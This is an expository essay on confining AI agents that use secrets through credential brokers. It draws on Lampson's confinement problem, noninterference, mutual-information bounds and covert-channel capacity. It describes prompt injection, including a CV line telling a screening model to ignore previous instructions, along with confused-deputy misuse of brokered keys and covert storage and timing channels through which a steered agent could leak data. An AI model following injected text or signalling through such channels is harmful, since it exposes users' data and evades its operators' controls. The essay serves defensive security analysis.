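# Can an AI agent be confined if it never sees secrets but still acts in the world?

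## The confinement problem and agents that use secrets they cannot read

The confinement problem in computer security is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass that data to anyone who has no right to it. The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed it in 1973 for programs on shared computers, and AI agents have made it current again. An agent is a language model that runs other software and acts on someone's behalf, often with that person's passwords, keys and private records. Many operators now keep the passwords and keys out of the text the agent reads and have a separate program use them. But the agent can still act, and other people can see much of what it does.

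### A key the agent never reads

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a program that calls a paid translation service. Every call must include a key, a long random string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone with a copy of the key can spend the developer's money, so the developer would rather not show it to the agent.

*Manage credentials*, a page in Docker's documentation, describes one way to arrange this. The agent runs inside a closed-off virtual machine, which holds only a dummy value, such as "proxy-managed", in place of the key. A proxy, a relay program on the developer's own computer, intercepts each request that leaves the virtual machine. If the request is going to a service for which the developer has stored a key, the proxy writes the real key into the request's header and sends the request on. The translation service receives a valid key, does the work, charges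 the account and replies to the agent.

A trusted program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf is called a broker, and the dummy value is called a placeholder. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends the same pattern, in which the agent can make the calls "but it never sees the credential itself".

What it means for an agent to "see" a secret depends on how the agent works. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around the model builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either answers the user or outputs a tool call, which is a request for outside software to take an action such as running a command, fetching a page or sending a message.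 The software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and returns the longer prompt to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a closing message to the user.

The model's context is all the text it can read when it chooses its next action, including the user's words, the contents of any file the agent has opened, and the results of earlier tool calls. Hiding a key from the agent therefore means keeping the key out of the context and out of every file or reply that a tool call could bring into the context.

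The context mixes text from people with very different authority over the agent. A web page that the agent fetched sits beside the user's instructions, and an outsider can plant instructions in that page for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. Databases had a similar problem for years, with data being treated as commands, and programmers fixed it by separating the two. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never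 have a complete fix and that designers should limit the damage instead.

A sandbox can limit the damage by restricting which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Docker's version is a virtual machine in which the agent has administrator rights. Outside it, the agent can reach the folders the developer shares, the network addresses a policy allows, and a few services the developer has connected.

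A sandbox gives poor protection if it contains the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an earlier design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's engineers considered narrowly limiting what each credential could do, but that meant guessing what a model could not do with a limited credential, and the models kept getting more capable. They instead moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox and had a proxy make the authenticated calls.

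### Lampson's customer, service and owner

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to someone else, its owner. The customer has to give the service the data it needs to do its job, such as a person's income for a tax calculator. Access controls can already stop the service from reading anything the customer has not granted, but Lampson points out that it can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, in which case the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence for a claim. Or it may leak the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign.

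Lampson addressed the leak and required that a solution's rules hold for any program, including one written to escape. A confined program may stop working or get stuck trying to break out, as long as it cannot leak information.

Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with the obvious ones. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. A service can also write the data to a file in the owner's directory, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, or send it in a message to another of the owner's programs. Less obviously, a service can signal to a second program by opening and closing a file, because some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. It can also encode data in the amount of its bill, or vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect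 as a change in performance. Lampson credits the file-lock and machine-load examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

The machine-load leak is noisy because other programs also affect performance. Lampson notes that a service with any nonzero effect on performance can still leak the customer's data reliably with a suitable encoding, although the rate (the channel's capacity) may be very low.

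He sorted the channels into three classes. Storage channels use state that the operating system keeps, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. He put every channel listed here in this class except the bill and the machine load. Legitimate channels, like the bill, are ones that the service uses in its normal business. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", and his example is the system load.

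The bill counts as legitimate because the owner has to know what to charge, so the service must send it. But the service picks the amount, and that choice can carry information. If a charge could be any of 1,024 different sums without looking odd, the choice among them carries ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A strict format for bills can limit the leak to between a few bits and some tens of bits, by Lampson's estimate, but it can't reduce it to zero.

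His remedy is for the customer to compute the bill. He admits that this seems absurd at first, but observes that industry buys things this way all the time. The vendor publishes its prices, and the buyer works out the sum and sends a purchase order, which the vendor may refuse. A trusted intermediary could also do the calculation from a published formula. This closes the leak because the service no longer chooses anything that the owner sees in the bill. The sum may still depend on the customer's data, for instance if the price depends on the number of records, but only as the formula specifies, and the customer can work that out before agreeing. Whoever accepts or refuses the order must not have read the data, since the decision would then leak a bit.

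### Rules for a confined program

The purchase order is one case of a more general rule, and Lampson arrives at that rule by discarding or repairing simpler ones.

A confined program must first be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information inside itself from one call to the next. Total isolation, under which the program makes no calls on any other program, would then be enough to confine it. This rule is sound but unworkable, because it also forbids calls on the supervisor, the core of the operating system. The file-lock leak uses an innocent-looking supervisor call, and the machine-load leak needs no explicit call at all.

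Under the revised rule, called transitivity, a confined program may call any program the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must also be confined. Data can then circulate among confined programs without getting out. But the supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to deserve the customer's trust, which requires someone to list and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity". For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a sufficient list.

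He thought storage channels were fairly easy to block once found. For example, the supervisor can block the file-lock signal by giving the reading program its own copy of a file as soon as someone else tries to write to it. The writer then never learns that anyone was reading the file.

Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels. The caller must be able to determine everything that the confined program puts into these channels, whether that is the sum on a bill or the pattern of disk use. The supervisor must then make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but warned that it could take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to leave the covert channels open but limit their capacity.

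### How the word "covert" widened

Later writers use Lampson's term more broadly than he did. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* says that Lampson's covert channels excluded both storage channels and legitimate ones, whereas the field now calls storage and timing channels covert and treats messages hidden inside legitimate traffic as "information hiding". The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, the "Orange Book", already used the broader sense. Its *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one process writes stored state, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process changes its use of the system's resources so that another observes a change in response time.

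An experience of Millen's shows why storage channels came to be classed as covert channels. He had just proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of access rules for classified information, when the kernel's designer explained that a process with high clearance could signal to one with low clearance by using up the disk quota. Every access obeyed the rules, but the processes could communicate through state that no one had thought of as a file.

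The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* states that there is in theory no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels, and keeps the distinction only for consistency with the Orange Book. Under the definition it prefers, communication between two programs is covert if and only if the security policy forbids them to communicate, whatever mechanism they use. According to the guideline, there is therefore no point in asking how a program might covertly release data that the policy already lets it release through ordinary requests. An agent that may post freely to any website doesn't need a covert channel, so measuring its subtle ones would be wasted effort until someone restricts what it may do openly.

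### What changes when the program is not given the data

Applications of Lampson's problem to AI have mostly kept his starting point, in which the program has the data and must not pass it on. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) keeps it too, and cites Yampolskiy's 2012 work on confining AI as an earlier extension that dealt with a single agent. Schroeder de Witt modifies Lampson's billing example by placing the billing routine inside a proprietary program that the customer can neither run nor rewrite, and by assuming the customer can tell only whether a charge is roughly plausible. Masking then fails, and the only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the estimated capacity of the channel times the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that even a low limit may offer little protection if the program understands the data, because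 it can use a single bit to leak the most damaging fact in the record, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

The agent in the translation example never received the key, so it cannot hide the key's digits in a bill, a file lock or a pattern of disk use. Lampson worried about leaks of this kind. The protection covers only the key, but it holds even if the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

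The gain is also narrow, because the broker withholds only one string. The agent's context still contains the developer's source code, the user's messages, and whatever records the task required. For that data, the agent is in the same position as Lampson's service, which could leak its customer's data to its owner. Anyone who can observe what the agent sends or changes can take the owner's role, and prompt injection lets an outsider do so without having written the program.

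Lampson's rules are also harder to apply to an agent than to his service, partly because of memory. The loop that Bolin describes depends on carrying each result forward into the next prompt. The model keeps nothing between requests, so Codex resends the conversation every time, or a condensed version once it grows too long. An operator could therefore come close to Lampson's memoryless program by wiping the transcript and files after each task. Many products keep this information instead, since users want an agent to remember. Docker's virtual machines keep their state across restarts, and Docker also offers a store of shared skills (instructions and scripts for agents). A sandbox with write access to that store can change what an agent in another sandbox later reads. In Lampson's terms that is a storage channel, and Docker warns that sharing the store puts the participating sandboxes inside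 the same trust boundary.

The agent cannot be totally isolated, because it has to call the translation service. Transitivity helps with the broker, which the developer trusts, but not with the translation service, which the developer does not control and which receives whatever the agent sends.

Masking still partly works. The broker, not the agent, determines what goes into the header that carries the key, which is the purchase-order idea on a very small scale. But the agent chooses the text it submits, how many requests it makes and when it makes them. To mask those as well, the developer would have to fix them in advance, which would leave the agent with nothing to choose and make it of little use.

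### Three questions

Whether a broker "stops leakage" thus runs together three questions with different answers.

An agent that never reads a secret directly can still learn about it from replies, error messages and delays. Some services repeat a request's headers in an error message, which may expose the key to the agent. For one of its types of stored secret, Docker's proxy searches replies for the value, in its original form and in several common encodings, and blanks it out, but Docker says this filtering cannot guarantee that the secret stays hidden. How much the agent can learn also depends on the kind of secret. A reply showing that a random key works reveals almost nothing about its digits, but if the secret is a sensitive fact with two possible answers, one difference in behaviour can reveal it completely. The strictest standard for preventing such leaks is noninterference, under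 which changing the secret changes nothing the agent can observe.

The question of what an agent can cause others to do with a secret goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users did not. In the version given in a set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills, although the user had gained no new permission and learned no secret.

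A broker can end up in the compiler's position. If an outsider's text steers the agent, the agent's requests look like any others to the broker, which adds the key. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Programs in Docker's sandbox, for example, can request signatures made with SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines and to sign code, but Docker notes that "they can't read or copy a private key". An attacker who steers the agent could still get a malicious change signed without seeing the key.

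The broker by itself does little to protect the other information the agent knows, since that information is already in the agent's context. An allowlist of network addresses limits the possible recipients, but the agent can still send data to any address on the list, as Anthropic's guide acknowledges. The guide also warns that the agent might use credentials with broad powers on an allowed site to move data out through that site. In the translation example, the agent could paste private source code into the text it submits for translation. The broker would attach the key, and the service would accept the request and charge the developer for it.

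## What an agent can reveal about a secret it never received

The reason to hide a key from an agent is that the agent cannot pass on information that never reached it. The exact statement of this principle matters because it includes a condition on the agent's surroundings that is easy to break. Computer scientists stated the principle in 1982 as a property that a system either has or lacks, and information theory gives a version measured in bits.

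### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer system as a machine with users, commands that change its state, and a rule that determines what each user sees in each state. One group of users is noninterfering with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group can see.

To check this, take any sequence of commands from all the users and delete the first group's commands. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every possible sequence, everyone in the second group sees the same output after the shortened sequence as after the full one. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting that file are noninterfering with some user, then that user must always get the answer that the file doesn't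 exist, even after someone else has created it. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, noninterference became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of classification.

The developer's setup with the translation key fails this test if one applies it literally. If the command that stored the key with the broker is deleted, the translation service starts refusing requests, so the agent can tell whether a key exists. The developer wants a slightly weaker property, that swapping one working key for another changes nothing the agent can see. Smith's 2009 paper *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* uses noninterference in roughly this sense, requiring a program's public outputs to be independent of its secret inputs.

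Even that requirement is often too strict. Smith points out that a password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possible password. An election has to publish a tally, and the tally depends on the votes. Both systems violate noninterference, which doesn't distinguish a tiny leak from a total one.

### Mutual information

Measuring a leak starts with the uncertainty about the secret S, which information theory calls its entropy and writes H(S). If S has n equally likely values, its entropy is log<sub>2</sub> n bits, so a coin toss has one bit and a random four-digit code has log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. In general, H(S) is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) over the possible values, weighted by each value's probability p.

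Now let V be the agent's view, meaning everything it can observe. H(S | V) is the uncertainty about the secret that remains, on average, for someone who knows the view. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

I(S; V) = H(S) − H(S | V)

Smith's slogan is that initial uncertainty equals information leaked plus remaining uncertainty. If a program takes a random 32-bit number and outputs its last 5 bits, it leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the secret and the view is zero exactly when the two are independent, which is when noninterference holds.

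The agent then acts. Let Y be everything an observer can see of its behaviour, including the words it writes, the actions it picks, their order and their timing. Suppose that the secret affects Y only through the view. Lecture notes from TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, suggest thinking of the last variable in such a chain as drawn with knowledge of the middle one, but without using the history of the first. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it S → V → Y. The data-processing inequality follows:

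I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; V)

In lecture notes for a Duke University course, Xie summarises the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof splits the information that V and Y together reveal about S in two ways. It equals what V reveals plus what Y adds once V is known, and in a Markov chain Y then adds nothing. It also equals what Y reveals plus what V adds once Y is known, and that addition can't be negative. So Y alone reveals at most as much about S as V does.

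If the view is independent of the secret, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too. The agent may write in code, time its pauses, or signal by choosing between two harmless actions, but none of this will carry information about the secret. It might write the correct key by chance, but it would have been just as likely to write that string if the key had been different.

This protection is much stronger than checking what the agent sends. A filter on the agent's output has to recognise the key in every encoding the agent might use, and a better model can find more encodings. The inequality holds regardless of the model's honesty or ability, even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely.

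The inequality also shows the difference between withholding a secret from a model and asking the model to keep it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies a version that excludes leakage the policy permits. If the software removes everything that depends on the secret before the model generates its answer, the remaining leakage is zero. Marking the secret as confidential in the prompt does not guarantee this, because the secret is still part of the model's input.

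### What counts as the view

The argument now depends on whether V includes every path from the secret to the agent. Goguen and Meseguer had to make a similar assumption. They took their output rule to cover all the information the system gives users, and did not try to describe what users might learn by other means.

An agent's view includes replies, error messages and whether each request succeeded or failed. It also includes delays, even if the model has no clock. An agent in a loop usually waits for one reply before making its next request, so if some values of the secret make the broker slower, the next request goes out later, and an outside observer can detect a delay that the model did not notice. An analysis that counted only the text in the context as the view would miss this path, because the secret would affect Y without passing through V.

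An agent's memory can hold information from before the task began. The agent may have read a key last month, when its operator still kept keys in an ordinary file, and saved a note about it. It may also combine small clues from many runs. Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless would prevent both. An operator who lets an agent keep notes has to treat them as part of the agent's view and count clues over the life of the secret.

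Some secrets are safe even though they leak completely by this measure. The public half of an SSH key, which anyone may read, in principle determines a private key that would produce valid signatures. An agent that has read the public half therefore has all the information it needs to sign, but the key is protected because using that information would take an enormous amount of computation. Smith's framework deliberately assumes the worst case and ignores how much computation an attack would take, and he lists combining it with the computational methods of cryptography as future work. For signing keys, then, the developer can't get the zero-bit guarantee and relies on the cryptography as well as the broker.

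### Counting the replies

When the view does depend on the secret, there is a simple upper limit on the damage. Suppose the agent makes n requests, and the reply to request number i can take m<sub>i</sub> forms that the agent could tell apart. If nothing else in the view depends on the secret, then

I(S; V) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> m<sub>1</sub> + log<sub>2</sub> m<sub>2</sub> + … + log<sub>2</sub> m<sub>n</sub>

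The limit comes from the chain rule for mutual information, which expresses what all the replies reveal as the sum of what each reply adds to the earlier ones. No reply can add more than its own entropy, which is at most log<sub>2</sub> m bits for a reply with m possible values. By the data-processing inequality, the same total limits what the agent can reveal to anyone else.

The limit holds even if the agent chooses each request based on earlier replies. Köpf and Basin modeled this kind of adaptive attack and used the model to work out how much an attacker still doesn't know after a given number of requests.

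In practice, the hard part is counting everything that can vary. A broker's choice between "accepted" and "rejected" conveys up to one bit per reply. If each answer can also arrive after any of four distinguishable delays, there are eight possible observations, which can convey up to three bits. A missing reply is a ninth possible observation.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the same arithmetic to the requests an agent sends. A noiseless channel with M distinguishable outputs carries up to log<sub>2</sub> M bits per use, and noise reduces that amount. Metere puts a checkpoint between the model and the host's software to map each tool call to one of the agent's declared capabilities or to a refusal. Ten declared capabilities give eleven possible outcomes, so at most about 3.5 bits per call. But that figure counts only the type of call. A call that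 posts a message also carries the message, which could hold thousands of bits, so the limit means little unless something else fixes the contents.

### A four-digit code

Suppose a broker holds a random four-digit code, which has 13.3 bits of entropy, and the agent may send requests whose replies depend on the code. The table compares three kinds of reply.

| What each reply reveals | Possible replies | Information in the first reply | Replies needed to be certain of the code |
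|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a guess equals the code | 2 | about 0.0015 bits on average | up to 9,999 |
| Whether the code is below a chosen number | 2 | up to 1 bit | at most 14 |
| One of five status messages | 5 | up to 2.3 bits | at least 6 |

The equality test reveals so little because its result is nearly always the same. The guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which would give the agent all 13.3 bits. Otherwise, the agent rules out only one code. On average, it learns about 0.0015 bits per guess. A comparison that splits the 10,000 codes into equal halves reveals a full bit. A status with five possible values reveals log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, if all five are equally likely.

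An equality test reveals even less about a longer secret. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that checking one guess against a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> bits on average. The same check leaks one bit to someone who has already narrowed the password down to two equally likely candidates, because a match and a mismatch are then equally likely. The leak therefore depends on what the agent already knew as well as on the test.

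Equality tests and comparisons both have two possible replies, so the reply-counting limit is ten bits for ten replies of either kind. Smith improves on this by counting whole sequences of replies. Only k + 1 sequences are possible for k equality tests, because further tests add no information once a guess succeeds, while k comparisons can produce 2<sup>k</sup>. If the secret is uniformly random and the broker's replies involve no randomness, the chance of then naming the secret in one try is the number of possible sequences divided by the number of possible secrets. For the four-digit code, that is 11 in 10,000 after ten equality tests and 1,024 in 10,000 after ten comparisons.

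This refinement can make the limit useful for a long key. Two hundred yes-or-no replies could carry up to 200 bits, more than a 128-bit key contains, so the simple limit doesn't rule out revealing the whole key. If all 200 are equality tests, the exchange can end in only 201 ways, and the limit falls below 8 bits.

Banks met the same problem with hardware that stores and checks customers' PINs. Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, found a way to determine a four-digit PIN in an average of 15 guesses, when the designers had intended about 5,000. They estimated that an attacker could discover roughly 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 by plain guessing. A random four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits of information, so 15 guesses reveal about 0.9 bits each. The designers had expected each guess to rule out one PIN, but the equipment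 allowed guesses that could rule out many.

A broker like Docker's protects the translation key better. The agent never submits a guess at the key, and the service treats all valid keys the same way, so ordinary successful replies reveal almost nothing about the key's digits. An unusual reply could still expose the key, such as an error message that repeats the request's headers.

Average figures hide that danger. Smith compares two programs, illustrated here with a random 256-bit key. One outputs the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs the number 1. The other always outputs the key's last 33 bits. On average the first leaks about 32.2 bits and the second leaks 33, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first gives away the entire key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 223 bits to guess. Smith therefore proposes measuring a leak by how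 much it raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. For a deterministic program and a uniformly random secret, this measure equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so counting distinguishable outputs gives some protection against rare, large leaks that an average would miss.

### Charging for information when the agent reads it

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such a limit into the software that runs agents. L3M is a runtime from Amazon, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Its existing version limits which files, networks and tools each agent can use, but not what the agent does with information it has legitimately read. The paper warns that "Bounded authority is not secrecy", because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish.

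An appendix describes a design, not yet implemented, for closing this gap. Each piece of stored data carries a label such as "payroll". Whenever data with that label enters an agent's state, whether from a file, a web page, a tool or another agent, the runtime adds the data's size to a running total for the label. It counts data when the agent reads it because a model can rephrase or encode what it has read, after which the output doesn't show where the information came from. By the data-processing inequality, the agent can't reveal more payroll information than it took in, however much it writes.

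The design keeps a second total of everything the agent has sent since it first read data with the label. The leak can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that has read 64 bytes of private data and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes. Taking the smaller figure for each request separately and adding the results would overstate the limit as 100 bytes.

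Eisenach and colleagues state that the bound holds only if the meter covers every path into the agent. In their design, the central dispatcher does the accounting, so the runtime meters every new tool from the start. Anything that matches no rule counts as non-public. Data from the trusted software, such as the system prompt and the clock, is not counted.

The free clock seems to leave a gap. Every L3M agent can read the time, so an agent could time a broker's replies and learn about a secret from the delays, which add no bytes to any total. The paper excludes side channels from its threat model, so its bound covers the contents of replies but not secret-dependent delays, which would have to be removed separately.

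Eisenach and colleagues treat timing more carefully in a related example. A private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access. It sends questions to a researcher agent that has network access but can't read the code. If the private agent's entire correspondence is padded to k bytes, everything the researcher sends out can reveal at most 8k bits about the code, however many pages it fetches. The padding is necessary because message length would otherwise reveal information. The number and timing of the messages must also be fixed or counted, and L3M does not yet enforce a budget for them.

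A stricter proposal is to let the private side send only a choice from a menu. Choosing one of 256 options reveals at most eight bits, no matter how much private data went into the choice. But the menu must be free of private data, or its contents will reveal information too.

A working meter would record zero bytes of a key held by a broker. It would record the full size of a payroll file that the agent must read to do its job, so the upper limit would not rule out a leak of the whole file. The inequality is most useful for secrets that the agent doesn't need to read.

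### Random keys and guessable facts

This argument works well for a random key. If a good random-number generator produced the key and nobody has copied it elsewhere, the developer's source code, emails and calendar contain no information about its digits. The developer can therefore make what the agent sees independent of the key by controlling the few paths from the key to the agent.

A sensitive fact about a person, by contrast, is linked to other facts about them. Suppose an agent books a patient's appointments while a broker withholds the diagnosis field. The agent can still read the patient's pharmacy receipts. Say 1% of people have the condition, and 90% of them take a certain drug, compared with 1% of everyone else. In a group of 10,000 people, 189 would take the drug, and 90 of those would have the condition. A receipt for the drug therefore raises the probability that the patient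 has the condition from 1% to about 48%.

Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out this problem, which they call the aggregation problem. It is the logical or statistical inference of unauthorised information from authorised information. The data-processing inequality still applies to the patient's case, but I(S; V) is now well above zero before the agent has made any request, and hiding the field does not reduce it.

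The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of harm. A yes-or-no fact that is true of 1% of people, such as a diagnosis, has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so even complete disclosure counts as a tiny leak on average. A limit of one bit per day would be very strict for a 128-bit key but would not protect the diagnosis at all. Schroeder de Witt points out that a single bit can leak the most damaging fact in a record. This applies to what the agent learns as well as to what it sends.

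Separate pieces of information can also combine. One tool might report an employee's total pay and another the bonus, and anyone with both can subtract to find a salary that neither tool was supposed to disclose. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies a version of this problem in a chain of agents, each with a private value. It bounds what the last agent's output reveals about all the values by a sum with one term per agent. Each term has two parts: what an agent's output reveals about its own value when taken alone, and what the output reveals in combination with the earlier agents' values. Testing the agents one at a time misses the second part. The derivation assumes that the private values are independent of one another, but different records about the same person rarely are.

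Passwords that people choose fall somewhere in between. An agent that never sees a password may still have in its context the pet's name and birth year it was built from. A few equality tests could then be enough to find the password, though they would be useless against a random string. Developers who rely on a broker therefore have good reason to use machine-generated credentials.

### What the broker sends

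The inequality limits only what passes through the agent. In the translation example, the broker also sends the secret to the outside world in the request's header. The broker's message, B, depends on the agent's request and directly on the secret, so the chain S → V → Y does not limit how much B reveals. B can contain the whole key even if the agent's own text carries zero bits about it.

Sending the key is harmless when the message goes to the translation service, which needs it. But the agent helps decide what the broker does, so the confused-deputy problem remains even when the agent's text reveals nothing. Whether an attacker can misuse the key depends on the broker's rules about where the key may go and which requests may carry it.

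## How much a covert channel can carry

The data-processing inequality sets no useful limit on leaks of the source code and messages that an agent has to read. The remaining limit is how many bits per second the agent's visible behaviour can carry to an observer.

Researchers on military computer systems studied how much a covert channel can carry from the 1970s to the 1990s. They usually considered two programs on one machine: High, which is allowed to read classified data, and Low, which is not. The operating system forbids High from sending anything to Low, but High may contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that signals to Low by a path the rules don't cover. An agent that an attacker has steered is like High, and anyone who can watch what the agent does is like Low.

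### Listing what programs share

Lampson doubted that anyone could find every channel in a system of moderate complexity. In 1983 Kemmerer proposed a systematic way to search, the shared resource matrix. The analyst draws a grid that pairs every operation a program can ask the system to perform with every attribute of the things programs share, such as the amount of free disk space. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. Kemmerer wanted the method to work at every stage of building a system, so he tried it on an English description, a formal specification and the program code of one example system.

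A small matrix for a file system might look like this:

| Operation | Contents of a file | Whether a file is open for writing | Free disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file for writing | | R, M | |
| Write to a file | M | R | R, M |
| Read a file | R | R | |
| Delete a file | M | R | M |

Writing to a file counts as reading the free space because the write fails when the disk is full. A column can be a channel only if it contains both letters, because one program must be able to change the attribute and another must be able to notice the change. All three columns qualify, but the access rules control only who may read each file's contents and do not cover the other two attributes. The middle column is Lampson's file-lock signal, and the last is the disk-quota signal that surprised Millen.

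*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes the remaining steps. The analyst first adds indirect reads. If the system computes a bill from the number of records processed, a program that reads the bill also learns something about that number, so that cell needs an R too. The analyst then eliminates a candidate if the policy already lets the two programs communicate, if the candidate carries nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same program. For each remaining candidate, the analyst looks for a scenario in which High could actually signal to Low. Some candidates fail at this stage because the necessary conditions never arise when the system runs.

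One of Gligor's examples is a covert channel that relies on ordinary Unix behavior. Unix refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it. Suppose Low creates a directory that only High can look inside. High either puts a file there or leaves the directory empty, and Low learns one bit by trying to delete it. No other program can disturb the signal. Closing the channel would require changing a convention that existing programs may depend on.

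The matrix is only as complete and accurate as the system description used to build it. Gligor reports a comparison for three internal variables in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix. An analyst filled in one matrix from the reference manuals, and an automated tool then examined the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

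Tools that trace information flow through a formal specification often report covert channels that do not exist. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, one such tool flagged 68 suspicious flows, 14 of which caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

A developer who lets an agent call outside services would have trouble applying any of this, because the developer cannot inspect the services' code and has only their public documentation. That kind of source left out half of the operations in Secure Xenix.

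### Whether storage and timing can be separated

The Orange Book required a search for storage channels in systems at assurance class B2 and added timing channels only at the next class up, so it mattered to vendors which kind a channel was. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, objected that some channels have aspects of both kinds and do not clearly belong to either.

The best-known hard case is the disk-arm channel. High positions the disk's arm by choosing which part of the disk to read. Low then requests data on both sides of that position, and the order in which its two requests finish shows where the arm was. The arm's position is stored state, as in a storage channel, but Low can only infer it from the timing of events, though it needs no clock. Millen recalls that Wray described this as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and adds, "Or maybe it was a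 storage channel with a timing exploitation."

Wray proposed a model that allows for channels that mix storage and timing, and a method for constructing all the channels in a system that have timing characteristics. Gligor explains why a channel can so easily change from one type to the other. Every covert channel needs some state to hold the signal, even if only for a moment, and the receiver needs to know when to look at it. The channel counts as a timing channel if the receiver relies on a clock, and as a storage channel if the sender instead sets a second stored value to show that the signal is ready.

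In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) avoid the difficulty by classifying channels by what Low receives. In a storage channel, Low receives different replies that all take the same time. In a timing channel, Low always receives the same reply, but after different delays. In a mixed channel, both the reply and the delay vary. By this definition, most of an agent's activity on a network is a mixed channel, since an observer may see both which page the agent requests and when.

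### Capacity without noise

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the capacity of a channel in 1948. Let X be the symbol that the sender puts in and Y what the receiver observes. The sender can do nothing about noise but can choose how often to use each symbol. Capacity is the mutual information between X and Y under the best choice:

C = max I(X; Y)

With suitable coding, a sender transmitting at a rate below C can make errors as rare as they like, but no coding can achieve this above C. I(S; V) in the previous section measured how much one particular secret affected the agent's view. Capacity is a property of the path alone, and it assumes the sender uses the path as well as possible.

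Millen (1987) connected capacity to noninterference by showing that, in Goguen and Meseguer's model and others like it, information flows if and only if the corresponding channel has a capacity above zero.

The formula gives bits per use, but for covert channels the rate per second usually matters more. The two are not proportional if some symbols take longer than others, because the sender then has a reason to favour the quick ones. Moskowitz and Kang therefore divide by the average time per symbol, E(T), before choosing the best mix:

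C<sub>t</sub> = max [ I(X; Y) / E(T) ]

For a channel without noise, Shannon found an easier method, which is to count messages. Suppose the sender has two symbols, one that takes 1 unit of time and one that takes 2. Let N(T) be the number of different messages that take exactly T units. Each message ends either with the short symbol, added to a message of length T − 1, or with the long one, added to a message of length T − 2. So

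N(T) = N(T − 1) + N(T − 2)

This rule generates the Fibonacci numbers. There are 89 possible messages of length 10, enough to convey about 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bits per unit of time. There are 10,946 of length 20, or 0.67 bits per unit. In the long run, each extra unit of time multiplies the number of messages by a constant factor x, and substituting x<sup>T</sup> for N(T) gives

x<sup>−1</sup> + x<sup>−2</sup> = 1

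The positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 1.618, or 0.694 bits per unit of time.

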